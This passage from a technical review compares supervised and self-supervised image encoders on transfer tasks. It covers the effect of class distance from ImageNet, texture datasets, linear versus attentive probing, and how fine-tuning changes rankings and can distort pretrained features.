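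The distances come from WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy, in which "tiger cat" lies under "cat" and everything lies under "entity". Let $p(c)$ be the share of all entries that lie under entry $c$. The information content of the entry is $\mathrm{IC}(c)=-\log p(c)$, which is high for narrow entries and zero for "entity". The similarity of two classes, known as Lin similarity, depends on the narrowest entry that contains both of them, $\mathrm{LCS}(c_1,c_2)$:

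$$\mathrm{sim}(c_1,c_2)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{IC}(\mathrm{LCS}(c_1,c_2))}{\mathrm{IC}(c_1)+\mathrm{IC}(c_2)}$$

In an invented dictionary of 10,000 entries, a single class has an information content of 9.2. If the narrowest entry that two classes share is a group of ten cats, that entry's information content is 6.9 and the two classes' similarity is 0.75. If they share only "animal", which covers 4,000 entries, their similarity is 0.10. A new class's similarity to ImageNet is its similarity to the closest of the 1,000 pretraining classes.

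Sariyildiz and colleagues removed the pretraining classes, every broader class that contains one of them, all classes of people, and classes with fewer than 782 images. Further filtering left 5,146 classes. They ranked these by similarity to the pretraining classes and cut the ranking into the five levels, each with about 1.1 million training images. They then froze 31 encoders and fitted a logistic regression on each level. The table gives accuracy with all the labels for the supervised ResNet-50 and four of the ten self-supervised ones.

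| Encoder | ImageNet | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| DINO | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 62.6 |
| SwAV | 74.3 | 70.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 61.4 |
| BYOL | 73.5 | 69.7 | 65.6 | 61.5 | 60.4 |
| MoCo-v2 | 70.1 | 67.1 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 |

Accuracy fell with distance for every encoder, and L5 was the hardest level. The supervised encoder lost 7.9 points between ImageNet and L1, while DINO lost 3.7. Between L1 and L4 the two lost similar amounts, 9.8 and 8.5 points. Most of the supervised encoder's extra loss relative to DINO therefore appears at L1, where the classes are first new, and further distance adds to it slowly.

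To check whether the more distant levels simply contain harder classes, Sariyildiz and colleagues fine-tuned the supervised ResNet-50 on each level and compared it with the frozen version. The frozen features fell further behind the fine-tuned ones as distance grew, so at least part of the drop comes from the features. The results also depend on how distance is measured. When they ranked the same classes by the similarity of their written descriptions, the distant levels were noticeably easier than those based on WordNet.

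### How distance moves the crossing point

Sariyildiz and colleagues also fitted the same 1,000-class logistic regression with 1 to 128 labelled images per class. The next table shows the supervised ResNet-50's lead over DINO's ResNet-50, in points.

| Labels per class | ImageNet | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21.4 | +6.1 | +3.1 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +22.6 | +5.7 | +3.2 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
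| 8 | +18.6 | +3.8 | +2.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | +14.8 | +1.9 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| 32 | +11.7 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −2.4 |
| 64 | +9.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 | −3.2 | −3.4 |
| 128 | +6.7 | −2.0 | −3.2 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| All (732 to 1,300) | +1.0 | −3.2 | −4.1 | −4.2 | −4.5 |

On L1, DINO overtakes the supervised encoder between 32 and 64 labels per class. On L4, the two already match at eight. Repeated draws of the labelled images changed each score by only 0.1 to 0.3 points at eight or more labels, so the exact crossing points are uncertain, but DINO clearly catches up earlier on L4. BYOL and SwAV overtake the supervised encoder later than DINO, between 64 and 128 labels on L1 and between 16 and 32 on L4.

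This is more direct evidence about the number of labels than the 169 encoders of Dubois and colleagues, because here one encoder was pretrained with labels and the other without. Both are ResNet-50s with 2,048 features, pretrained on the same images, and the classifier and the number of classes stay the same. Adding labels is enough to reverse the ranking of a supervised and a self-supervised encoder, and the number needed depends on how close the new classes are to the pretraining classes. The two encoders' training recipes still differ, so the crossing points are specific to this pair.

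Distance may also explain why the nine datasets of the 2021 comparison showed no trend when sorted by labels per class. They lie at different distances from ImageNet, so they have different crossing points. The supervised encoder won the linear test only on Pets, which shares most of its breeds with ImageNet, and on ImageNet's own classes it leads at every number of labels. ImageNet has very few flower classes, which would put the crossing point for Flowers low, and the supervised encoder was already behind on that dataset with 20 labels per class. But on Cars it trailed by 13.7 points, far more than any gap in the table. Classes that subdivide a single pretraining class, as car models do, seem to be harder for supervised features than classes that are merely far from ImageNet's.

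Rankings also reverse as labels are added in two comparisons between supervised encoders. CutMix, a training method that pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 78.3%. On L1, it beat the ordinary ResNet-50 with one label per class (29.1% against 25.9%), fell just behind with four, and trailed with all the labels (64.8% against 67.9%). DeiT-S, a supervised vision transformer with only 384 features, led the ResNet-50 on L4 at every label count up to 128 but was 0.2 points behind with all the labels. Its short feature vector is a plausible reason, given how dimension affected the encoders of Dubois and colleagues, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

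### Domain similarity and few-shot difficulty

Oh and colleagues measured closeness from the pictures instead of from a dictionary. They ran images from ImageNet and from each downstream dataset through a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, and averaged the features of each class. They then computed the earth mover's distance between the two sets of averages. Each class counts as a pile of earth whose size is its share of the images, and the distance is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other:

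$$\mathrm{EMD}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}},\qquad \mathrm{Sim}=\exp(-0.01\,\mathrm{EMD})$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the Euclidean distance between the averages of ImageNet class $i$ and downstream class $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is the amount of earth that goes from $i$ to $j$. The amounts are nonnegative and add up to 1, and no class gives or receives more than its share.

Suppose ImageNet had two equally sized classes with averages at 0 and 10 on a line. If a downstream dataset had two equally sized classes with averages at 1 and 12, the most efficient plan would move half the earth a distance of 1 and the other half a distance of 2. The earth mover's distance would be 1.5 and the similarity 0.985. If the downstream averages were at 30 and 40, the distance would be 30 and the similarity 0.74.

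The earth mover's distance counts every ImageNet class, including dogs and mushrooms, because all the mass has to be moved. ImageNet-CoG's WordNet measure uses only the closest class. A dataset of only sports cars would be very close to ImageNet by the WordNet measure, since "sports car" is an ImageNet class, but much less close by the earth mover's distance.

Similarity did not predict well enough which kind of pretraining would win, so Oh and colleagues added a measure of how hard a dataset is in itself. They trained a network with labels on 20% of the downstream dataset and tested it on 5-way 5-shot episodes from the rest. The resulting accuracy, in per cent, gives the few-shot difficulty:

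$$\mathrm{Diff}=\exp(-0.01\,\mathrm{Acc})$$

An accuracy of 90% gives a difficulty of 0.41, and 40% gives 0.67. The table lists their eight datasets from most to least similar to ImageNet. The supervised column gives the 5-way 5-shot accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet labels.

| Dataset | Similarity rank | Difficulty rank (1 = hardest) | Supervised accuracy | Better pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
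| Places (scenes) | 1 | 6 | 79.2 | self-supervised, narrowly |
| CUB (birds) | 2 | 3 | 83.9 | supervised |
| Cars | 3 | 4 | 66.4 | supervised |
| Plantae (plants) | 4 | 5 | 63.2 | about equal |
| EuroSAT | 5 | 7 | 84.7 | self-supervised |
| CropDiseases | 6 | 8 | 92.8 | self-supervised |
| ISIC | 7 | 2 | 44.1 | about equal |
| ChestX | 8 | 1 | 25.5 | about equal |

Oh and colleagues drew two conclusions:

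- If a dataset is unlike ImageNet, self-supervised pretraining is the better choice, and its advantage is largest when the dataset is easy.
- If a dataset resembles ImageNet, difficulty decides, and supervised pretraining is better on the harder datasets.

Relative error, $(E_{\text{sup}}-E_{\text{self}})/E_{\text{sup}}$, compares the two kinds of pretraining, and a negative value favours the supervised network. On CUB the value was −2.28. The supervised network was wrong 16% of the time, so the self-supervised one was wrong about 53% of the time. When the supervised network learned from Mini-ImageNet's 64 pretraining classes instead of all 1,000, the value was only −0.25. ImageNet's many bird classes probably account for much of the difference between the two values.

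These conclusions do not carry over directly to the 2021 encoders, because the self-supervised networks of Oh and colleagues never saw ImageNet. They trained on an unlabelled 20% of the downstream dataset (about 8,000 images for CropDiseases), while the supervised network trained on more than 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of labels with the effect of having seen images from the downstream dataset. It is most useful to someone who has unlabelled images from the downstream task. That person may not have to choose between the two methods, since training on ImageNet labels first and then self-supervised on the downstream images generally beat either method alone.

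Ericsson and colleagues' 2021 scores allow a rough check because all fourteen encoders were pretrained on the same ImageNet images. The supervised encoder was outperformed on the four distant datasets, which agrees with the first conclusion. Its large few-shot leads on Cars and Aircraft, where accuracy was fairly low, fit the second, but the same pattern would appear if accuracy on the other datasets were near its ceiling.

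### Five losses on twelve distant datasets

Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, removed the difference in pretraining images. They trained the same network on the same images with each of five losses:

- ordinary cross-entropy;
- the self-supervised contrastive loss of MoCo-v2;
- a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together all images that share a label;
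- cross-entropy plus the self-supervised loss;
- the supervised contrastive loss plus the self-supervised one.

Most of the twelve downstream datasets are very different from ImageNet. Three contain images of plants (CropDiseases, Flowers and a set of Australian weeds) and two contain satellite images. The others cover handwritten characters, house numbers, skin lesions, chest X-rays, faces from old Japanese paintings, sketches and DTD's textures. In the table, the linear and fine-tuned columns come from ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. The few-shot columns come from ResNet-18s pretrained on Mini-ImageNet's 38,000 training images, with a logistic regression fitted in each 5-way 5-shot episode.

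| Loss | Linear, 12 datasets | Fine-tuned, 12 datasets | Few-shot, 12 datasets | Few-shot, new Mini-ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.7 | 88.1 | 60.0 | 72.5 |
| Self-supervised | 79.7 | 88.4 | 61.2 | 67.7 |
| Supervised contrastive | 80.9 | 88.3 | 62.8 | 75.2 |
| Cross-entropy + self-supervised | 80.2 | 88.4 | 63.7 | 76.1 |
| Supervised contrastive + self-supervised | 81.3 | 88.6 | 63.5 | 72.8 |

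On new classes from Mini-ImageNet, which resemble the pretraining classes, cross-entropy beat self-supervision by 4.8 points. On the twelve other datasets, it trailed by 1.2 points. Both tests used the same network, classifier, number of classes and number of labels, so the change of dataset reversed the ranking. The same reversal appeared with one and with 20 labels per class.

The linear and few-shot columns come from different encoders, so the table cannot show how one encoder's rank changes between the two protocols. It does show that an encoder trained with labels can transfer well to distant datasets. The supervised contrastive loss uses the same labels as cross-entropy, and it beat the self-supervised loss in both frozen-feature tests. As with Kornblith and colleagues' nine losses, transfer depends a good deal on how the loss uses the labels.

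Cross-entropy went against the twelve-dataset average on four datasets, where its 5-shot score was higher than the self-supervised loss's. Islam and colleagues nevertheless write that the contrastive losses did better than cross-entropy on every dataset. The clearest exception is CropDiseases, where cross-entropy scored 86.6% and the four other losses between 83.3% and 84.7%. It also beat all four with one and with 20 labels per class. But in linear evaluation with ResNet-50s, cross-entropy came last on CropDiseases, with 97.2% against at least 98.8% for the others.

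Colour probably explains the few-shot result on CropDiseases. It is likely to help in recognising a diseased leaf, and all four contrastive recipes alter the colours of the training images. In an appendix, Islam and colleagues report that training a cross-entropy network with MoCo's image alterations lowered its 5-shot accuracy on CropDiseases from 86.6% to 82.1%, lower than with any of the other losses. Those alterations include colour changes, greyscale and blur.

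The same experiment weakens the main few-shot result. With MoCo's image alterations, the cross-entropy network's few-shot average over the twelve datasets rose from 60.0% to 61.3%, about the same as the self-supervised network's 61.2%. The cross-entropy network's small few-shot deficit on distant datasets may come from the alterations rather than the labels. The evidence for its linear deficit is stronger, because it still trailed the self-supervised ResNet-50 by about four points after the same change.

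### What the last layers keep

To see why contrastive features transfer better, Islam and colleagues measured the similarity between layers with centred kernel alignment, as Kornblith and colleagues had done for their nine losses. Identical layers score 1. The similarity between the final stage and the initial stages was only 0.10 in the cross-entropy network, 0.12 in the supervised contrastive network, and highest in the self-supervised one. Early layers respond to edges, colours and simple patterns, so Islam and colleagues conclude that the final features of contrastive networks keep more of this low- and mid-level information, which a new task can use. The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is small, and similarity between layers is only indirect evidence of what the features contain.

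As with the nine losses, the networks differed mainly in their late stages. In the final stage, the similarity between cross-entropy and self-supervised features was 0.47. It was 0.42 between cross-entropy and supervised contrastive features, although both of those networks learned from the same labels.

The cross-entropy network's average linear accuracy on the twelve datasets improved very little after 80 passes over ImageNet, while the contrastive networks' accuracy kept improving. Islam and colleagues infer that a network trained with cross-entropy learns its transferable features early and learns details specific to ImageNet's classes in later passes.

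The other explanation Islam and colleagues favour is that images of one class should stay well spread out, but their measurements support it only in part. The average cosine distance between two images of the same ImageNet class was 0.32 for cross-entropy, 0.45 for the supervised contrastive loss and 0.54 for self-supervision, the expected order. But the network trained with cross-entropy plus the self-supervised loss had the most compact classes, at 0.28, and still beat plain cross-entropy by 4.5 points in linear evaluation. They suspect that their measure misses something about how the features are arranged.

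### Textures

DTD is far from ImageNet in a different way, because its labels name textures that different kinds of object can share. Images of a snake, a sock and a cliff face can all be labeled "banded". ImageNet's labels name the object, so they would put those three images in different classes and put a banded sock in the same class as a plain one.

As with the two convertibles, cross-entropy training pulls the socks' features together, while contrastive training pushes them apart, and the socks' patterns are an obvious way to distinguish them. Cropping in contrastive training probably helps too, because two crops of one photograph may show different parts of an object but the same surface.

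The table shows DTD results from three studies, with gaps calculated from the unrounded scores. For the 2021 comparison by Ericsson and colleagues, the self-supervised column shows the best score among the thirteen encoders.

| Study | Test | Supervised | Self-supervised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson and colleagues | linear | 72.2 | 78.6 (DeepCluster-v2) | 6.4 |
| | 5-way 20-shot, nearest centroid | 86.6 | 87.6 (BYOL) | 1.0 |
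| | fine-tuned | 73.3 | 75.2 (SwAV) | 1.9 |
| Islam and colleagues | linear, their own supervised network | 65.5 | 72.2 (MoCo-v2) | 6.7 |
| | linear, PyTorch's supervised network | 71.7 | 72.2 (MoCo-v2) | 0.5 |
| | 5-way 5-shot, ResNet-18 | 57.6 | 61.4 (MoCo-v2) | 3.7 |
| | fine-tuned | 73.3 | 75.5 (MoCo-v2) | 2.2 |
| | fine-tuned on 1,000 images | 60.4 | 63.0 (MoCo-v2) | 2.5 |
| Luo, Zhang and colleagues | small tasks, fine-tuned | 74.7 (Swin-B) | 75.3 (EsViT, Swin-B) | 0.6 |

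Supervised features do worse on textures than self-supervised features in every row, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test and on the two networks compared.

The two large linear gaps have different causes. Ericsson et al. and Islam et al. both tested PyTorch's supervised ResNet-50, which scored about 72% in each study. It was only 1.7 points behind MoCo-v2 in the first study and 0.5 in the second. The 6.4-point gap in the first study arose because DeepCluster-v2 was much better than MoCo-v2. The 6.7-point gap in the second arose because the supervised network that Islam et al. trained themselves was much worse than PyTorch's, although it was better on ImageNet. They trained it for 400 passes over the data instead of about 100, and they suspect that the schedule made the difference.

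In the few-shot test of Ericsson and colleagues, the supervised encoder came first on every everyday dataset except Flowers and DTD, the texture dataset. On DTD it ranked fourth of fourteen, up from ninth in linear evaluation, so its rank improves on textures as it does on the other datasets, but from a lower starting point. The few-shot gap of 1.0 is about the size of the two confidence intervals added together (±0.49 and ±0.45), and accuracies near 87% leave less room for differences than accuracies near 75%.

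Fine-tuning narrowed the gap in both 2021 studies. In the study by Ericsson and colleagues, it raised the supervised encoder's score by only 1.1 points and lowered DeepCluster-v2's by 3.8 and SwAV's by 1.9. The highest DTD score in that study came from linear evaluation. With 80 labelled images per class, retraining the whole encoder seems to have damaged features that already suited the task. In the study by Islam and colleagues, fine-tuning improved both networks, the supervised one by 7.8 points and MoCo-v2 by 3.3.

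For recent encoders, the gap between supervised and self-supervised pretraining on textures has almost gone. On the DTD tasks in FewTrans, Luo, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, the two large supervised encoders pretrained on the standard ImageNet set, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, scored 73.9% and 74.7%. The three large self-supervised encoders pretrained on the same set, a masked autoencoder, iBOT and EsViT, scored 74.0%, 74.9% and 75.3%. The confidence intervals were about ±1.1 points. Swin-B and EsViT, which differ by 0.6 points, give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture. More pretraining data had a far bigger effect, with DINOv2 reaching 82.6% and CLIP 83.5%.

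Training with labels does not always harm texture features. The weakness appears mainly when cross-entropy features are tested with linear evaluation. On DTD, the supervised contrastive network of Islam and colleagues beat MoCo-v2 in both linear evaluation (74.0% to 72.2%) and 5-shot episodes (65.4% to 61.4%). Plain cross-entropy with MoCo's image augmentations also beat MoCo-v2 in the 5-shot test, with 64.4%, but trailed it in linear evaluation, with 66.7%.

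### The objection that ImageNet networks rely on texture

A well-known result seems to contradict this. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested convolutional networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The networks tended to classify that image as an elephant. If supervised networks rely so heavily on texture, their features ought to be good at recognising it.

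But a network can use texture as a clue without keeping it as a separate property. To recognise an elephant by its wrinkled grey skin, it must detect the skin in some layer and use it as evidence for "elephant". Its final features can then place wrinkled skin near elephants and wrinkled cloth near shirts, with no direction that means "wrinkled" in general. To do well on DTD, a linear classifier needs such a direction, or at least enough information to build one.

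None of the studies compared here tests this distinction directly, by having encoders tell textures apart while the object stays the same. The closest evidence comes from Stylized ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues made by repainting each ImageNet photograph in the style of an unrelated painting, so that shape still indicates the class but texture does not. Islam and colleagues pretrained encoders on it with each of their five losses and repeated the linear evaluation.

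| Linear accuracy on DTD | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65.5 | 54.4 |
| Self-supervised | 72.2 | 64.0 |
| Supervised contrastive | 74.0 | 61.9 |

The objection is partly right. Once texture stopped predicting the class, the cross-entropy network lost 11.1 points on DTD, so relying on texture during ordinary pretraining does leave information useful for texture tasks in the final features. But the self-supervised network lost 8.2 points, so its texture features also depend on natural textures in the training images. Its lead over cross-entropy grew from 6.7 points to 9.6.

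Texture bias does not clearly separate the two kinds of encoder either. Islam and colleagues tested their networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet on the stylized images. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 7.5% for the cross-entropy network and from 66.1% to 5.3% for the self-supervised one. Both kept less than a tenth of their accuracy when the textures were wrong, so a shared reliance on texture cannot explain why one does better on DTD.

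## What happens to the ranking when the encoder is fine-tuned

Tests on frozen features favour encoders whose output already suits a simple classifier. Full fine-tuning removes much of that advantage, and in the 2021 comparison by Ericsson and colleagues, the leading encoders performed almost equally well after it. Several protocols lie between a frozen encoder and a fully fine-tuned one, and each step toward full fine-tuning helps some pretraining methods much more than others.

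### Five encoders under four protocols

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* reports ImageNet accuracy for many encoders under k-nearest neighbours, linear evaluation, attentive probing and full fine-tuning. The table shows five ViT-B/16 encoders pretrained on ImageNet without labels. MAE (masked autoencoder), SimMIM and BEiTv2 learn by filling in hidden patches, DINO learns by self-distillation, and iBOT combines the two.

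| Encoder | k-nearest neighbours | Linear | Attentive | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| iBOT | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| SimMIM | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| Best minus worst | 61.9 | 27.5 | 16.6 | 2.2 |

The gap between the best and worst encoder shrinks at every step. SimMIM scores 62 points below iBOT with k-nearest neighbours but only 0.2 points below it after fine-tuning. DINO drops from second place to last. The fine-tuned scores come from each method's own paper, and the papers altered the training images differently, so differences of a few tenths of a point between these scores mean little.

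The number of weights trained on the labels grows from 0.8 million in the linear test to 1.4 million in the attentive test and 87 million in full fine-tuning.

### Noise that a fitted classifier can ignore

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier weights each direction of feature space by how much the features vary along it, whether or not that direction carries information about the image. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* identifies one kind of useless variation in masked models by computing the principal components of each model's patch features, the directions along which the features vary most. In every model trained with masking, some leading components tracked whether a patch was on the left or right of the image, or at the top or bottom. DINO and DeiT3, a supervised transformer, showed no such pattern. The training task itself probably causes the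 effect, because a network has to keep track of where a hidden patch is in order to fill it in.

To find these components automatically, the researchers compared each component's response to ImageNet photographs with its response to synthetic noise images. A component that responds in the same way to both carries no information about content. They then reduced such components with a fixed projection:

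$$\hat z=(I-VWV^\top)\,z$$

Here $z$ is a patch's feature vector, the columns of $V$ are the principal components, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, between 0 and 1, set how strongly to suppress each component. The projection needs no training and improved k-nearest-neighbours classification and segmentation for masked models.

The correction should matter much less to a fitted linear classifier. If every entry of $W$ is below 1, the projection is invertible, so any linear classifier on the corrected features has an exact equivalent on the original ones. Averaging the patches also removes most of the problem, because a component that depends only on position then adds the same constant to every image. The correction can change the result only through the penalty on large weights, which depends on the scale of each feature. This is derived from the algebra, not measured, but it agrees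 with the table, where MAE scores 21.6 points higher with linear evaluation than with k-nearest neighbours and DINO scores 1.2 points higher.

### Letting the probe choose its patches

When the probe can learn how to weight the patches, MAE gains 7.9 points and SimMIM gains 13.6, while DINO and iBOT gain 0.5 each. DINO's pretraining already produces a summary of the whole image, so learning one in the probe adds little.

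In an experiment on MAE, most of the gain depended on choosing patches rather than on the extra weights in the probe. A linear classifier on the plain average of the patches scored 66.7%. Adding a learned matrix before the classifier raised this to 68.0%, which must reflect easier training, because a matrix followed by a linear classifier is still a linear classifier. Using twelve learned weightings of the patches without the matrix gave 72.1%, and using both gave 75.1%.

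The choice of probe also changes the order of encoders. MAE trails BYOL by 6.6 points in linear evaluation but passes it with a different probe (75.6% against 75.1%), and CAPI, a masked method, passes CLIP (83.6% against 83.4%). Both leads are small, and the MAE encoder is a transformer while the BYOL one is a ResNet-50.

*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* provides a cleaner comparison because it reports both scores for encoders of the same design. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and on iNaturalist 2021, a dataset of species photographs, for ViT-L/16 encoders pretrained on ImageNet without labels.

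| Encoder | ImageNet, linear | ImageNet, attentive | iNaturalist, linear | iNaturalist, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimDINOv2 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 69.0 | 77.1 |
| iBOT | 80.3 | 79.2 | 66.5 | 74.3 |
| Bootleg | 79.1 | 80.6 | 61.2 | 77.1 |
| MAE | 75.5 | 79.5 | 51.8 | 76.3 |
| data2vec 2.0 | 72.7 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| I-JEPA | 68.4 | 72.3 | 41.1 | 61.3 |

The upper two encoders learned by comparing several altered copies of each image, and the lower four learned from a single masked copy. On iNaturalist, iBOT leads MAE by 14.7 points with a linear probe but trails it by 2.0 with an attentive one, and data2vec gains 31.2 points from the change of probe alone. On ImageNet, iBOT does slightly worse with the attentive probe than with the linear one, perhaps because the attentive probe has more weights to fit and little to gain. Bootleg is the paper's own method, so its authors had a reason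 to get the most out of it, but they took the iBOT and MAE weights from the official releases.

Neither study's table includes an encoder trained on class labels. A supervised transformer learns its summary directly, as DINO does, so it would probably gain little from attentive probing and fall relative to masked models. This is a guess that needs testing on downstream datasets.

### Unfreezing a single block

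The best-known evidence that linear scores can mislead comes from the 2021 masked autoencoder paper, in which Kaiming He and colleagues used ImageNet labels to fine-tune the last few of a ViT-L's 24 transformer blocks.

| What the labels retrain | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 73.5 |
| Classifier and half of the last block | 79.1 |
| Classifier and the last block | 81.0 |
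| Everything | 84.9 |

Fine-tuning just one of the masked autoencoder's 24 encoder blocks closes two thirds of the gap between linear evaluation and full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning four or six blocks brings the score close to that of full fine-tuning. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, beats the masked autoencoder in linear evaluation but scores lower once one block is fine-tuned, and is 2.6 points behind with four. Kaiming He and colleagues conclude that the masked autoencoder's features are strong but non-linear, so they contain information that a linear classifier cannot use.

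*Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) found a similar reversal with a method that adds a contrastive loss to masking. MoCo v3 scored higher in linear evaluation, but the combined method was 3.8 points ahead after one block of each encoder was retrained.

The masked autoencoder's final layers explain much of this. The network is pretrained to predict pixels, and the layers closest to the output specialise in that task. Kaiming He and colleagues varied the depth of the decoder that makes the predictions. With a one-block decoder, the encoder has to do more of the pixel prediction itself, and its linear accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 73.5% with an eight-block decoder. After fine-tuning, the two versions scored 84.8% and 84.9%, because training on labels had changed the layers in which they differed.

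Across the 19 versions of the masked autoencoder in the main experiments by Kaiming He and colleagues, the correlation between linear and fine-tuned accuracy is about 0.5, or about 0.35 without the version that did worst after fine-tuning. Their description of the two as "largely uncorrelated" is therefore a little too strong. But linear accuracy spans 14.3 points across those versions and fine-tuned accuracy only 2.6, so a large difference in linear accuracy does little to predict the size of the difference after fine-tuning.

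Later work repeated the pattern. *Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* (2023) trained a second network to choose which patches to hide. This raised a ViT-B's linear accuracy from 63.7% to between 66.7% and 68.8%, depending on how the researchers initialised that network. After fine-tuning, the original masked autoencoder scored 83.26%, the new method 83.32% and a rival method 83.34%. The spread of 0.08 points is 40 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

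### Why full fine-tuning narrows the gaps

Pretraining methods differ mainly in the late layers, as did the networks trained with the nine losses that Kornblith and colleagues compared. Fine-tuning rewrites these layers, so the score then depends more on the earlier layers, which are similar across methods.

With plentiful labels, an encoder trained from scratch can also reach much of the accuracy of a pretrained one. The next table shows the ImageNet accuracy that He and colleagues report after full fine-tuning.

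| Starting point | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| DINO | 82.8 | not reported |
| MoCo v3 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 85.9 |

For ViT-B, the best pretraining method scores 1.3 points higher than training from random weights, so every other method that helps falls within that range. For ViT-L, which is larger and overfits more easily, pretraining adds 3.3 points, and the differences between methods are also larger.

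Fine-tuning results also depend on the training recipe, which can favour one kind of pretraining. In earlier work, ViT-L trained from random weights on ImageNet did worse than smaller networks, and He and colleagues needed strong regularisation to get it above 82% accuracy. The Bootleg paper fine-tuned all its encoders with a recipe optimised for MAE and found smaller differences than under probing. Bootleg was still best with all the ImageNet labels and with 1% of them. But with LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to fixed weights, data2vec came first among the ViT-L encoders.

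The choice of pretrained encoder can still matter a good deal after fine-tuning on tasks other than ImageNet classification. Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned supervised and self-supervised encoders for object detection on COCO and scored them by average precision, which measures how accurately a model finds and labels objects. With ViT-L, the supervised encoder and MoCo v3 both scored 49.3, and the masked autoencoder (MAE) scored 53.3. With ViT-B, the scores were 47.9, 47.9 and 50.3. MAE also scored highest at labelling every pixel in ADE20K images, where the ViT-L scores were 49.9 for the supervised encoder, 49.1 for MoCo v3 and 53.6 for MAE. MAE would look like the weakest of the self-supervised encoders in linear evaluation, but after fine-tuning, its ViT-L encoder beat the supervised one by about four points on both tasks.

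### Gains that shrink as labels accumulate

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, measured the benefit of pretraining in labels saved. Let $a(n)$ be the accuracy of a network trained from random weights on $n$ labelled images, and $a_{ft}(n)$ the accuracy of a pretrained network fine-tuned on the same number. If $\hat n$ is the number of labels that the network without pretraining needs to catch up, the utility is

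$$U(n)=\frac{\hat n}{n}-1,\qquad\text{where } a(\hat n)=a_{ft}(n)$$

If a pretrained network with 100 labels matches one trained from scratch with 500, the utility is 4, meaning pretraining saved four labels for every one used. A utility of 0 means pretraining saved no labels.

To have as many labels as they wanted, Newell and Deng rendered up to 480,000 images per dataset from 3D models of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and aeroplanes. They could switch on random textures, colours, viewpoints and lighting to make the task harder. They pretrained small ResNets on these images with four methods:

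- a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it;
- rotation, which predicts how far someone has turned the image;
- CMC, a contrastive method that matches an image's brightness channel to its colour channels;
- AMDIM, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of an image at several layers.

Utility was high with few labels and fell towards zero as the number of labels grew, for every method and task. It reached zero before the accuracy of the network without pretraining levelled off. Newell and Deng infer that pretraining helped mainly by reducing overfitting. If it had helped the network fit the training data better, some of the benefit should have remained with many labels.

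Linear evaluation did not predict which method would be most useful in fine-tuning. AMDIM had the best linear score on seven of the eight versions of the data. On the hardest version, a linear classifier scored 74.5% on AMDIM's features, 69.0% on CMC's and 32.9% on rotation's. But in fine-tuning, AMDIM's utility was consistently lower than that of both CMC and rotation. The ranking also changed with the task. CMC was best for recognising objects and their orientation, rotation for labelling pixels, and AMDIM for estimating depth.

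Newell and Deng's study is old, uses images at most 128 pixels wide, and compares pretraining only with random weights, not with supervised pretraining. Its finding that utility vanishes also does not hold for every network, since the masked autoencoder still gained 3.3 points on ViT-L with all 1.28 million ImageNet labels. The study did find that utility was always higher with a ResNet-50 than with a ResNet-9, which fits the larger gain for the larger transformer.

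### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning usually starts with a pretrained encoder and a new final layer, called the head, with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that this combination can spoil features that were good to begin with. They analysed a network with two linear layers, in which an encoder $B$ turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$ and a head $v$ turns those into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. For squared error on one training example with target $y$, the gradient that changes the encoder is

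$$\nabla_B=2\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,v\,x^\top$$

The factor in brackets is the current error. With a random head, the error is large at first, so the encoder receives large updates while the head is still wrong. With a good head, the error is small from the start, so the encoder changes little.

Because of the factor $x^\top$, an update changes the encoder only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If no training input varies in some direction, the encoder's response to that direction stays the same, but the head, which is shared by all directions, adapts to the directions that changed.

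In this invented example, the input is two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is $15x_1+15x_2$. The pretrained encoder computes a single feature, $4x_1+4x_2$. A head with weight 3.75 gives the correct output for every input, but $x_2$ is 0 in all the training examples.

| | Feature | Head | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | | | 15 | 15 |
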